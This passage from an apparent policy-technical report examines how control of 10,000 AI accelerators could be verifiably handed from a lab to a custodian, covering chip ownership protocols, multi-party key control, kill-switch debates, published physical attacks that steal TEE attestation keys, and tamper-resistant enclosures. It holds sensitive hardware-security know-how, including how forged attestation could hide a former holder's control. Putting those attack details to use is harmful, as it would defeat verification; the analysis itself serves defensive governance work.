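4. The custodian writes a signed configuration, with all its public keys, to a spare page of the chip's memory. It restarts the chip, which checks the configuration.
5. The custodian installs its own firmware in the unused half of the chip's storage and restarts the chip again. If the firmware doesn't start, the chip returns to the lab's configuration and firmware, and the custodian can try again.
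6. The custodian signs an activation command containing the chip's current nonce. The chip copies the custodian's configuration over the lab's and locks itself to the custodian.

The chip generates a new nonce after each successful command. An old unlock command that the lab had saved would fail, because it would contain the wrong nonce and the chip would no longer have the lab's public key to check it with.

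The lab would have to sign 10,000 unlock commands, one for each chip. A verifier could keep them as a record that the lab had named this custodian as the next owner of those chips. The verifier would also have to confirm that the custodian had finished the transfer, because a chip that stopped after step 5 would still have the lab's configuration in force. OpenTitan lists erasing the previous owner's firmware as an effect of activation but marks the setting for this as unimplemented, so a careful custodian would do the erasing itself.

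#### A report that identifies the owner

Nvidia's attestation reports look the same before and after a sale, but OpenTitan's would change. According to OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, each chip has a creator identity from the factory and generates a new owner identity at each transfer. The creator identity signs a certificate for the owner identity, and the owner can add its own certificate. A remote verifier could therefore learn that a genuine chip had changed owner and that the custodian recognised it.

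This would be much better evidence than anything the H100 can supply, but it concerns only the right to choose firmware. A former holder with a login to the server could still switch it off or run jobs on it.

#### What the previous owner and the maker keep

OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes an optional feature that lets the outgoing owner or the maker attach conditions, such as particular fuse settings, when approving the next owner's keys. Later transfers can't remove those conditions, so the custodian would have to check the lab's approval for them before accepting it.

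The maker can approve a new owner for an unlocked chip, but it cannot unlock a chip that already has an owner. This protects the custodian if the lab later persuades the maker to help it regain control. It also means that an unwilling lab could block the transfer by destroying its keys first, because the maker could not unlock the chips and they would go on accepting only the lab's firmware.

The maker keeps a less direct power because it signs the firmware that carries out the ownership checks. If it could get a new version installed, it could change the checks.

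After the transfer, the custodian can limit the damage from a stolen key. OpenTitan has an unlock key separate from the owner key, so the owner can keep the more valuable owner key offline. The custodian can also choose a setting that stops the unlock key from changing the owner. If the lab had used the same setting, it would have to reverse that setting with its owner key before step 2.

### Ownership without an introduction

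The Open Compute Project, through which companies share designs for data-centre hardware, has a simpler protocol called Device Ownership Transfer. Hillier and Zhang, both of Nvidia, wrote it, according to its revision history. It uses a code key to check the firmware and a lock key to authorise any change to the code key. Firmware needs the owner's signature as well as the maker's, so the custodian could block firmware that Nvidia had signed but could not run firmware without Nvidia's signature.

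To give up a device, the lab asks it for a challenge and signs the challenge with its lock key. The device erases the lock key and moves the code key to temporary memory. When the power goes off, the code key disappears too, and the device returns to a default state in which it checks only the maker's signature. The custodian then installs and locks its own keys.

The lab never has to name the custodian or even know who it is. That makes resale easier, but it leaves no signed record of who gave the device to whom, and it lets whoever reaches a blank device first become its owner. Hillier and Zhang's list of threats to the design includes an attacker who installs keys while the parts are in transit. In a handover, the lab could do the same if it still had a login to a server's management computer. The custodian could discover this by querying the device for its state and key hashes. It would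 be safer for the custodian to take over the management computers first and then lock each device as soon as it powers up, because a locked device ignores key changes that lack the right signature.

Several other details matter for a handover:

- **Old firmware.** Each transfer resets the device's minimum firmware version to the maker's baseline. An old version with a known flaw might become acceptable again until the custodian raised the minimum.
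- **Choice of challenge.** An owner may have the device issue a random challenge, a fixed number for each device, or one fixed value. With one fixed value, anyone who obtained a single signed unlock could use it on every device with the same lock key.
- **Saved ownership records.** In Caliptra, an open-source root of trust that is adding this protocol, the device ties its ownership record to a secret in the silicon and to a row of fuses. Each change of state burns one fuse. If the lab saved its old record and restored it later, the record would no longer match the fuses.
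- **A limited number of transfers.** Locking and unlocking uses two fuses. CHIPS Alliance's *Integrator's Guide* gives a default of 256 fuses, enough for 128 cycles, and recommends at least 64. Once they are gone, the device forgets its owner every time it loses power. A lab could sabotage a device by locking and unlocking it over and over before delivery.

#### The maker's override

CHIPS Alliance's *DOT I3C Recovery Protocol* lets the maker of a device with Caliptra remove an owner without the owner's consent, because owners lose keys. The server's management computer sends the device the maker's public key, and the device compares the key's hash with one stored in its fuses. The device then issues a challenge. If the maker's signature on the challenge is valid, the device burns a fuse, erases the ownership record and restarts with no owner.

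Someone with the maker's key and access to the management computer could override the custodian's lock and take away its control of the chips. Hillier and Zhang allow makers to offer an option that disables this override when an owner locks the device, and Caliptra lets manufacturers leave out the recovery key. A custodian should want one of these protections, but with either one, losing its own lock key could leave 10,000 chips with firmware that nobody could ever replace.

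#### Owners and tenants

Hillier and Zhang also suggest an arrangement for lending out a device, in which the tenant would hold the code key and the owner would keep the lock key. A lab that kept the chips in its own building might offer the custodian this arrangement and call it a transfer of control. The custodian would choose the firmware, but the lab could replace the custodian's key with its own at any time, so a verifier should ask who holds the lock key.

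#### Ownership vouchers

FIDO Device Onboard, a standard for connecting new devices to their owners' management systems, uses a voucher to transfer ownership. The maker creates the voucher and signs it over to the first buyer's public key. Each owner then signs it over to the next. When the device starts up at its new site, the custodian presents the voucher and proves that it holds the private key matching the last public key named there. The device proves its own identity with a device key, and *FIDO Device Onboard PS v2.0 20260402* (FIDO Alliance, 2026) defines a certificate for that key.

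A voucher could help the custodian's 1,250 servers find their new management system and reject the lab's, but it doesn't change which firmware the accelerators accept. The current version also lets a separate onboarding service act with a delegate key, so a verifier would have to check whether the lab had authorised one.

### Does any AI accelerator support this?

Public documentation does not appear to show that any current AI accelerator supports either OpenTitan's protocol or the Open Compute protocol. A chip could support one without its maker announcing it, but a custodian could not rely on that.

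Related hardware is closer to allowing a handover. The CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra's support for ownership transfer as work in progress, and lists Caliptra as a committed part of AMD's server products. On Nvidia's BlueField network processors, an owner today can choose the operating system but not the firmware beneath it. Nvidia signs the firmware, and a hash of its public key is in the fuses, according to Nvidia's *Secure Boot*. Nvidia lets owners enrol their own keys at a later stage of start-up, when the processor loads its operating system.

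Nvidia employees wrote the Open Compute specification, so the company understands the idea. Adding the protocol to an accelerator would probably require a new chip, or at least one with enough spare fuses and a root of trust that could run it.

### Three kinds of former holder

How much these missing features matter depends on who is giving up the chips. The table covers the case where the custodian has replaced every password and has the servers in its own building.

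| Key or authority | The former holder only bought the chips | The former holder designed them | The former holder is a state with power over the maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fused identity keys | In the chips, unless the lab extracted copies | In the chips, unless the designer kept copies from the factory | In the chips, unless the state obtained copies |
| Root certificate, revocation, reference measurements | Maker | Former holder | Maker, under the state's laws |
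| Firmware signing | Maker | Former holder | Maker, under the state's laws |
| Owner's key, if the chip has one | Custodian | Custodian | Custodian |
| Server-management credentials | Custodian | Custodian | Custodian |

#### A lab that bought its chips

This is the easiest case. Once the custodian changes the management credentials, the lab has no key left unless it extracted one from the hardware. It could regain control only by exploiting a flaw or getting help from Nvidia.

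The custodian still would not have strictly exclusive control, because Nvidia could sign firmware that changed the chips' behaviour. But the lab, not Nvidia, would be the party giving up control. Other states might accept Nvidia keeping its signing power if they believed it had no reason to help the lab. They might be less comfortable if the lab was one of Nvidia's largest customers.

#### A lab that designed its chips

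Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and has published little about the keys inside them. If Google controls TPUs as Nvidia controls its GPUs, it would still have nearly every key in the table after a handover, when it would be the former holder. It could sign new firmware for the chips it had handed over, then publish reference measurements that made the firmware look approved.

Google could give the custodian its private signing keys, but nobody could show that Google had kept no copies. Making the old keys useless would be better. Caliptra's companion controller has 16 slots for the maker's public keys, and its firmware can permanently invalidate a slot by burning a fuse. A TPU with a similar feature could switch to the custodian's key and then reject Google's. The custodian's public key would need to be in a slot already, or the design would have to let someone add it to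 an empty slot after manufacture.

An owner's key would also help, because the TPU would then refuse any firmware the custodian hadn't signed, even if Google had. But this protection depends on permanent start-up code that Google wrote, so the custodian would have to inspect that code and confirm that the chips contain it.

Even if the designer sincerely wanted to hand over control, the custodian would struggle to manage without its help. Somebody has to repair security flaws, and Google's engineers would be the ones who understood the hardware. The custodian would need the firmware's source code, the design documents and enough staff to use them. Otherwise it would have to install updates written by the former holder.

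#### A state with power over the maker

A state that holds none of the keys may still be able to make a company use them. If the United States government transferred Nvidia chips to an international custodian, Nvidia would still be an American company, and the government might order it to sign a particular piece of firmware, stop issuing updates or revoke the chips' certificates.

In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no higher court decided whether such an order was lawful. A foreign government would probably not want to rely on such orders being unlawful, especially as one about AI chips might be secret.

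The custodian can't remove a state's legal power by changing a setting on a chip. It can require its own signature as well as the maker's, or refuse updates. It can also keep its own records for revocation and reference measurements. Of these options, only refusing updates would keep new firmware out of today's accelerators. A Chinese handover of Huawei chips would raise the same problem with the states reversed.

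### Any three of five

Whoever held an owner's key would be powerful, and other states might not want one official to be able to reassign 10,000 chips. OpenTitan suggests that an owner could keep its key offline and require several parties to approve each use. Petrie and Aarne also want several parties to approve any new rules for their guarantee processor.

Suppose five governments share control and at least three must sign. The simplest method is to store all five public keys on the chip and have its firmware count valid signatures. Any of the ten possible groups of three can then meet the requirement, and the record shows which governments agreed.

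A chip that can check only one signature needs a different method. The governments can divide a single private key into five shares so that any three are enough to use it. A toy example with the secret number 5 shows how. Choose a formula that starts with the secret and has two further terms, and keep only the remainder after dividing by 17:

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x² (mod 17)

Government 1 receives f(1), government 2 receives f(2), and so on, which gives the shares 10, 2, 15, 15 and 2. Governments 1, 2 and 3 can recover the secret from theirs:

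3 × 10 − 3 × 2 + 15 = 39, and 39 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 17

Two governments alone could not rule out any of the 17 possible secrets. A real key is a number with dozens of digits. In a proper threshold signature scheme, the governments combine partial signatures and never assemble the key, since whoever assembled it could keep it. They also have to create the key jointly, because if the former holder created it and distributed the shares, the former holder would know the whole key.

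#### Choosing the number

A higher threshold makes it harder for the wrong people to sign and easier for nobody to be able to. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the former holder has a 5 per cent chance of obtaining each government's key, and that each government also has a 5 per cent chance of losing its own. If these events are independent, the risks are:

| Signatures required | Chance that the former holder can sign | Chance that too few keys remain |
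|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A three-of-five arrangement is a weaker compromise than it looks, because real governments are not independent. If all five bought the same secure device to hold their keys, one flaw in it could expose every key.

#### Collusion

Alliances between key holders matter more than theft. If the former holder is one of the five governments with a key, it needs only two others to side with it to regain control. The parties would have to choose the other four so that no more than one was likely to do so. They would also need to protect the voting rule. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could change the rules for accepting future updates, so three governments could vote to remove the other two permanently. Requiring all five signatures to change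 those rules would prevent this, but the rules could then never be changed if a single key were lost.

Changing the members is awkward when they hold shares of one key. If a government leaves, the others can issue new shares, but the old shares still work together. At least three of the original five members would have to destroy theirs, and nobody can prove that they have destroyed a share. Installing a new public key on every chip is safer.

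#### Deadlock and lost keys

With a threshold of three, any three governments can also block a decision by refusing to sign. The harm depends on the decision. A blocked firmware update leaves the chips running the old version, but a blocked renewal of their operating licence stops them when the licence expires.

It would therefore make sense to let the custodian sign routine licence renewals alone, but to require three governments to approve a change of owner or firmware. Petrie and Aarne's design allows this, because it could require different stakeholders to approve different types of update. Losing one key would do no immediate damage, but after two losses the remaining three governments would all have to agree to any change of owner or firmware. They should replace a lost key while they still have enough signatures to do it.

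A quorum must also be enforced somewhere the custodian can check. Hillier and Zhang suggest that a signing service could confirm that several parties agree and then produce one ordinary signature. That works with simple hardware, but whoever runs the service could sign without asking anyone. No single operator could do this if the chip counted the signatures itself or the governments held shares of the key.

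### The dispute over kill switches

Customers and governments worry about the keys in the table even when no chip is changing hands, because anyone who can stop a chip remotely has power over whoever depends on it. Nvidia has repeatedly and publicly opposed remote disablement. In a company blog post in August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building kill switches or backdoors into chips would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. He rejected the comparison with software that finds or wipes a lost phone, saying that the phone's user chooses and controls that software.

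His point about security is serious, because a single key that could stop every H100 would be among the most valuable secrets in the world, and thieves would need to steal it only once. Ansari raises a similar concern about the guarantee processor, which creates a single point of failure by concentrating enforcement in one place.

Supporters of hardware controls can reply that much of this risk exists already. Nvidia could use its firmware signing key to authorise an update that stopped a chip, whether or not today's firmware has such a function. Even if the company truthfully denies having a kill switch, it could still write one. But customers decide when to install an update and can disconnect their machines, whereas an expired licence stops a chip even when it is offline.

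Reber's phone comparison also counts less against an owner's key than against a government's switch. If the custodian holds the key, the user of the chips controls the feature. A handover between a lab and a custodian doesn't require anyone outside the data centre to be able to turn it off.

#### China's questions to Nvidia

China's internet regulator worried about who would hold such a power when it questioned Nvidia in 2025 about the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. American lawmakers had been calling for location tracking on exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had kill switches or backdoors, but this did not settle the matter because, like a lab that says it has kept no password, the company had to prove that something did not exist, in a product whose firmware and design are mostly secret.

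Ansari counts sovereignty among the main threats to governing AI through hardware. A government that runs hospitals, banks or defence research on imported accelerators has good reason to refuse chips that a rival could disable. The rival's promises about how it would use that power don't help much, because a later government might not keep them.

#### Dividing the power

Supporters' main answer is to ensure that no state holds the power alone. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to be open source, free of any means of secret surveillance or control, and accessible enough for outsiders to check. If decisions also required a quorum, the United States could not disable a Chinese cluster on its own, and China could not block every decision.

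China might still lose a vote to the United States and two of its allies. The parties could give both countries a veto by requiring both their signatures plus a third. Nobody could then order a shutdown of either country's chips without that country's consent. But if the chips needed a licence to keep running, either country could stop them all by refusing to sign a renewal.

The way out of that problem is to choose what the chips do when nobody signs. They could run until they received a valid stop command, so a veto would keep them running. But whoever operates the chips could cut the network connection so that the command never reached them. A licence avoids this because the chips stop unless a new one arrives.

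If the custodian has moved the chips to its own building, a stop command might be enough, since the lab cannot physically block it and the other states would use it only if they lost confidence in the custodian. A stop command would be nearly useless for chips that stay with the lab, and the custodian would need to sign short-term licences itself.

None of this would reassure a state that suspected the chip didn't follow its own voting rule. Publishing the guarantee processor's source code lets a government study the design, but the government also has to confirm that the hardware in its racks matches the code. If an American company designed the chip and a third country manufactured it, China would have to open samples and examine them. If a third party built the guarantee processor into a replacement network card, a state could at least help choose who made the part that counts the votes.

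## Can someone with physical access defeat the proof?

Every signed report, timed reply and licence check depends on secrets and circuits inside a machine. Someone who can open the machine may be able to copy the secrets or change the circuits. In a handover, the danger depends on who has physical possession of the machines.

If the lab ships its 1,250 servers to the custodian, the main danger is that it copied a chip's key beforehand, because the key would still work after delivery. The lab could load the key into a cheap substitute, ship the substitute and keep the real chip. It could also pass off one of its own computers as a machine in the custodian's cluster. That wouldn't give the lab any computing power, but the lab would receive model files if the custodian sent them to every machine with a valid report.

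If the chips stay in the lab's building, the lab can keep attacking them. When the custodian replaces a stolen key, the lab's technicians can try to steal the new one. An inspection on the day of the handover is little use a week later, so the custodian needs continuous protection.

### How able is the attacker, and how afraid of being caught?

Ansari divides attackers into three tiers by ability. Commercial firms mostly look for logical flaws, such as weak checks on firmware or licences. Well-resourced groups outside government can physically attack selected devices with equipment that anyone can buy. States have semiconductor laboratories that can take a chip apart, probe it and rewire its circuits.

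O'Gara and colleagues use a scale from Aarne and colleagues (2024) that classifies attackers by how much they will spend and how much they mind being discovered. A minimally adversarial party spends little and is very anxious not to be caught. A covertly adversarial party will spend heavily but still wants to avoid discovery. An openly adversarial party spends heavily and doesn't mind being discovered.

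A former holder that cheats would probably do so secretly, at least at first, because its announcement that it gave up control is worthless once someone catches it. But a state that kept the chips in its own building might later break the agreement openly, and defences that only record tampering would not stop it.

### Attacks on real servers

The most relevant published attacks target the server's ordinary processor and its trusted execution environment. Among such environments, Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. Companies that rely on them used to argue that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment, and earlier research had put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers carried out such attacks with far cheaper equipment.

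The first group, at KU Leuven in Belgium, called its attack Battering RAM. KU Leuven (2025) reports that the hardware cost less than 50 euros. According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, the attack affects both SGX and SEV-SNP on servers with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now in common use. The second group's attack, WireTap, also worked on DDR4 servers. Its researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they had extracted SGX attestation keys, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one.

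The second group then extended its work to newer DDR5 servers. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) describes an attack that hobbyists could carry out for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. The group took an attestation key from a fully updated Intel server with Intel's highest trust status. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) showed that someone could take an even more valuable secret from AMD's Milan processors without opening the server.

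| Attack | Access needed | Products affected | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Limited physical access to the motherboard | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers | Access to protected memory | Physical attacks are out of scope |
| WireTap (2025) | Physical access | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 | SGX attestation keys | Physical attacks are out of scope |
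| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access and control of the operating system | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys; on AMD, a signing key from a program in a protected virtual machine | Intel: out of scope. AMD: no mitigation planned |
| Milan attack (2026) | Administrator's control of the server and its firmware; no physical access | AMD SEV-SNP on EPYC Milan | The secret from which a processor derives its attestation keys | AMD issued a notice about the first stage and said the second needed no action |

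The Intel generations in the table come from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice in which the company repeats that it does not promise its products will prevent such attacks. AMD took the same position, according to The Hacker News, which found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Intel told the researchers that it cannot fix the weakness with an update to existing processors, so the affected servers will remain vulnerable for as long as anyone uses them.

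The attacks are also quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 for TEE.fail. An engineer at Ritual, a company whose own product relies on TEEs, wrote the post. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, relays a figure of three minutes for TEE.fail. The two TEE.fail figures may cover different parts of the attack, but a technician on a night shift would have time for either.

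Given these costs, Ansari's tiers seem too reassuring, at least for the server's processor. Ansari expected commercial firms to mostly use logical attacks, but a lab that can buy 10,000 accelerators can also afford $1,000 of second-hand equipment.

#### Why the Milan secret is worse than one key

AMD designed SEV-SNP to survive the discovery of flaws in its firmware. Each processor has a root secret in its fuses and computes a different attestation key for each firmware version by hashing the secret repeatedly, more times for older versions. Nobody can run a hash backwards, so someone who breaks old firmware and finds its key cannot work out the key for the repaired version.

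Shen and Qin obtained the root secret stored in an AMD processor's fuses. With it, an attacker can calculate the key for any firmware version, including versions that AMD hasn't released yet. AMD cannot change the secret, so a firmware update does not restore trust in that processor.

Shen and Qin told AMD about the first stage of the attack in January 2026, and AMD asked them to keep it confidential until May. When they reported the second stage, AMD replied that no action was necessary because it depends on the first, which exploits a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. That offers little reassurance in a handover, because the lab would have had administrator's control of its servers for years and could have taken the secret from every Milan processor it owned without physically touching any of them.

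Milan dates from 2021 and is more likely to be in older servers. Shen and Qin demonstrated their attack only on that generation.

### Has anyone taken a key from the GPU?

None of these attacks took a key from a GPU, and nobody appears to have shown publicly that this can be done with an Nvidia data-centre chip. Chuang and colleagues nevertheless got past Nvidia's GPU attestation. Nvidia's confidential computing uses the processor's protected virtual machine as its trust anchor, the researchers told SecurityWeek (*New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*). Once they could forge the processor's attestation report, they presented an Nvidia report from a different computer as their own. They then ran GPU jobs with no protection while passing every check.

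The Nvidia report in that demonstration was genuine, signed by a real accelerator with approved firmware. But the processor's evidence that this accelerator served a protected virtual machine on this server was false.

In a handover, a lab with stolen processor keys could therefore make it look as if the custodian's software was running when something else was. It could not report accelerators that did not exist, because each of the 10,000 reports would still need a signature from a different genuine chip. Timed location checks would also still work, provided that the accelerator signs the reply itself.

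The number of keys the lab needs depends on how strict the verifier is. If the verifier accepts a report from any genuine Intel processor, one stolen key could sign for all 1,250 servers. Chuang and colleagues mention a stricter approach, which is to accept only listed processors that are known to be in secure places. The lab would then need a key from every server:

1,250 servers × 15 minutes ≈ 313 hours

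That is about eight working weeks for one technician, not counting failures or time spent moving between machines. A list makes the fraud slower and easier to notice, but a patient former holder could still complete it before the handover.

#### How much comfort is the lack of a published GPU attack?

Some people with physical access can defeat the proof. An H100's memory is in the same package as the chip, so equipment made for a server's removable memory could not simply be reused on it. Gu and colleagues reported that only one small security processor inside the chip can read the fused identity key.

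But few outsiders have been able to examine the GPU's security closely. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) attributes the difficulty of analysing the system to its complexity, proprietary design and lack of public specifications. A state laboratory that broke its security would have no reason to publish. RAND has warned that the H100's security features don't protect it from physical attack, so a verifier should treat the GPU's key as harder to steal than the processor's, but shouldn't assume it is safe.

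A stolen GPU key would do more damage, because it would also defeat location checks and nobody could replace it.

### Guards as a defence

Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks because they expect a cloud provider to guard the building. The Ritual engineer accepts much of this argument. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and several layers of access control. An attacker would have to bring equipment in, fit it to a running machine and get it out again, and several people would probably know.

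A custodian that has the chips in its own building can rely on its own guards to control physical access. It can't rely on the guards if the chips have stayed with the lab, because those guards work for the former holder.

Guards reassure a distant verifier only if the verifier knows that the processor is in the guarded building. The Ritual engineer points out that someone could run Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looks the same as one from Google's data centre. Intel has published a method called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a server's operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Resetting the processor to its factory state gives it a new identity, so reports forged under the old identity no longer match the operator's statement.

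This could be very useful in a handover. The custodian could reset the processors in all 1,250 servers on arrival and sign statements for their new identities. The lab could then no longer use any processor keys it had copied to pass the custodian's checks. But the software tools were not yet available when the engineer wrote, and the method covers Intel's processors, not Nvidia's accelerators. A rival state would also have to trust the custodian, because the signature is only the custodian's word that it holds the processor.

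### Seals and enclosures

Chips that stay in the lab's building need physical protection that the lab's own staff cannot remove undetected. A tamper-evident device shows afterwards that someone has opened it. A tamper-responsive device detects an intrusion as it happens and erases its secrets or disables itself.

Seals are the simplest form of tamper evidence. Petrie and Aarne suggest borrowing the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material, and most data centres already have cameras. Some Cold War seals turned out to be easy to defeat, but defeating the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing would be difficult, especially if inspectors combined several kinds of seal.

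Tamper response needs sensors. One common design embeds a fine mesh of wires in an enclosure's walls and measures its electrical resistance or capacitance, which change if someone drills through. Another fills the enclosure with radio waves and watches for changes in how they reflect. Other sensors can detect light, radiation, odd voltages or sudden cooling. The sensors have to work when the mains power is off, so the enclosure needs a battery. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that servers could also have a continuous power supply during shipment.

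The device's response to tampering can be mild or drastic. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a device that would wipe its signing key and could also blow large numbers of tiny fuses, permanently disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe alternatives, including a stored electrical charge strong enough to damage the circuits and a thin layer of reactive powder that would burn them.

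Wiping the key stops a chip from producing false evidence, but the chip can still compute unless it needs the key to start. Only disabling the chip helps against a former holder that wants the computing power and no longer cares about the evidence.

Drastic responses, such as destroying the chip, make false alarms expensive. As an illustration, if each chip's enclosure triggered by mistake once in a hundred years, a custodian with 10,000 chips would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each one destroyed a $31,250 chip, the custodian would lose roughly $3 million of hardware a year, plus the cost of interrupted training runs.

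#### Enclosures that contain the key

A third design takes the key from the enclosure itself. No two wire meshes are electrically identical, so a circuit can measure the mesh and turn the result into a secret key:

enclosure key = Derive(measurements of the mesh)

Each time the device starts, it measures the mesh, derives a key from the measurements and uses that key to decrypt something it needs, such as its firmware or its attestation key. Cutting the mesh changes the measurements, so the device derives the wrong key and the decryption fails. Engineers call the mesh a physically unclonable function. The chip fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose as a replacement for stored keys use a similar idea, but they identify the chip and do not change when someone opens the box around it.

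This arrangement needs no battery, because a server switched off in a lorry has no decrypted secret to steal. Once the server is running, its circuits hold the secret and someone could try to read it. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest switching the same mesh to active monitoring after start-up.

Petrie and Aarne also point out that if the enclosure key protects firmware that is the same on every chip, an attacker needs to obtain that firmware only once, perhaps from a dishonest employee of the manufacturer. The attacker could then run any chip without its enclosure key. Protecting a secret that differs from chip to chip, such as an attestation key, avoids this problem, but a chip that lost that secret could still run and would only stop producing evidence.

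#### What certification covers

FIPS 140, the US government's standard for devices that hold cryptographic keys, has four levels of physical security.

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show tampering |
| 3 | Erasure of secrets when someone opens a cover or door |
| 4 | Detection of entry from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

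Level 4 is close to what a chip in a former holder's building would need. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with that rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. They knew of no public report of anyone breaking one of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. The makers publish little about how the protections work, so outsiders can't judge them.

The rating does not guarantee that a device can withstand an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is unknown. Some proposals use the word "tamper-proof", which is therefore too strong by O'Gara and colleagues' definition: no relevant attacker could succeed within its budget.

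### Why accelerators are hard to enclose

The devices with top ratings are small cryptographic processors, and much of the research on tamper resistance concerns even smaller devices, such as smart cards. A B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so eight of them in one server give off up to 9.6 kilowatts. An enclosure for such a server has to release that heat and still keep probes out.

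If the protective layer goes between the chip and its cooling plate, it has to be very thin and conduct heat very well. If it goes around the cooling plate too, air or liquid has to pass through the layer. For air, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metallised foam with no straight path through it, whose shape the radio sensors could monitor. For liquid, the enclosure could have its own sealed loop, which would pass heat through the enclosure wall to the building's cooling water.

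Data has to cross the boundary as well. Anything that leaves the enclosure needs encryption to be safe from tapping, and that slows training, as Asad and Grunseid's tests showed. A larger enclosure avoids some of that cost because the fast links stay inside it, but it is more likely to contain something that needs repair. If each accelerator had a 5 per cent chance of needing attention in a given year, the chance for a whole enclosure of n chips would be

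1 − 0.95^n

That gives 34 per cent for a server with eight chips and 97.5 per cent for Nvidia's NVL72, a rack that joins 72.

| Boundary around | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | Tampering probably needs advanced laboratory tools | Heat and every data link must cross a very small boundary |
| One server | Fits standard dimensions | About one in three would need opening each year, on the assumption above |
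| One rack | Fast links between its chips stay inside | Nearly every rack would need opening each year |
| A whole data centre | Quickest to set up | One break-in gives access to everything |

Spare chips could reduce the need for repairs. A sealed rack might start with a few more accelerators than it needs and stop using those that fail. This suits a rack like the NVL72, where chips connect through central switches. It suits Google's TPUs less well, because they pass data to one another across a grid, and a failed chip leaves a gap in that grid.

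#### What anyone has tested

No one appears to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 of a tamper-responsive enclosure around a data-centre accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not extensively tested existing protections on these chips, and suggested starting with FPGAs (chips that users can reconfigure through software) if the accelerator makers would not cooperate. The radio-wave method has a prototype, but according to Petrie and Aarne, it had been tested only with metal probes.

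*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires accelerators that protect a model even when someone physically attacks the hardware, a requirement that existing hardware doesn't yet meet. It also calls for shielded racks, but shielding mainly keeps radio signals from leaking out and doesn't erase a key when someone opens the door. The standard is a sign that buyers may soon ask for such accelerators, which could encourage manufacturers to make them.

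### Backdoors built in before delivery

An enclosure also protects any backdoor already inside it. Ansari considers backdoors a more serious threat from states than tampering with finished chips. Probing or rewiring thousands of chips one at a time would be too expensive even for a state, but a single change during design, manufacturing or packaging would affect an entire production run.

A lab that bought finished accelerators could not have made such a change, but a company that designed its own could have, and so could a state with secret influence over the designer or the factory.

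Checking for such changes is getting harder because modern chips have smaller features and more layers of metal. O'Gara and colleagues observe that this makes it difficult for an inspector to find an added circuit, but also for an attacker to find the circuit they want to alter.

#### Open designs and sacrificed chips

If the guarantee processor's design is public, as Petrie and Aarne want, inspectors can scan randomly chosen chips to see whether the silicon matches it. Detailed scanning usually means removing a chip's layers one by one, so the chips in the sample are lost. If a fraction f of the chips contains a change that the scan would always recognise, the chance that a random sample of n chips misses it is about

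(1 − f)^n

The table shows how many of the 10,000 chips, at $31,250 each, the custodian would have to destroy for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

| Altered chips | Chips to destroy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 1 | $31,250 |
| 1,000 | 29 | About $900,000 |
| 100 | About 300 | About $9 million |
| 1 | 9,500 | About $297 million |

Sampling works well against a backdoor in every chip of a production run, which is the case that worries Ansari most. It has almost no chance of catching a single altered chip, but one chip provides little computing power.

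Much depends on the assumption that the scan always recognises a change. An inspector needs a trustworthy design to compare the silicon with, and Nvidia's designs are secret. Even a published design could contain a backdoor disguised as an honest mistake, and every chip would then match the design. Publishing lets outsiders look for such a flaw, but they may not find it.

The guarantee processor is a much better candidate for this treatment than the accelerator because it can be far simpler. Petrie and Aarne also suggest building it from FPGAs, whose regular structure makes physical oddities easier to spot. The owner loads the circuit design after manufacture and can vary it, so someone at the factory would find it hard to know where to put a backdoor. Another option is to use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act only when two agree, so that two of the companies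 would have to cheat in the same way. These measures would not reveal a backdoor in the accelerator itself, but a guarantee processor that controlled all the accelerator's connections could block outside commands meant to use one.

### Is it enough for tampering to leave a trace?

Perfect protection is probably unattainable, but Ansari argues that an agreement doesn't need it. The protection should make cheating cost firms and non-state groups more than complying, and leave evidence if a state attacks its own chips. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose seals and cameras can't physically prevent a government from taking nuclear material. But a government that breaks a seal has to expect inspectors to find out.

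Numbers favour this argument when the cheat needs many chips. Suppose the lab delivers 8,000 real accelerators and 2,000 substitutes with copied keys, and an inspector opens 20 at random. The chance that all 20 are genuine is

0.8^20 ≈ 1.2 per cent

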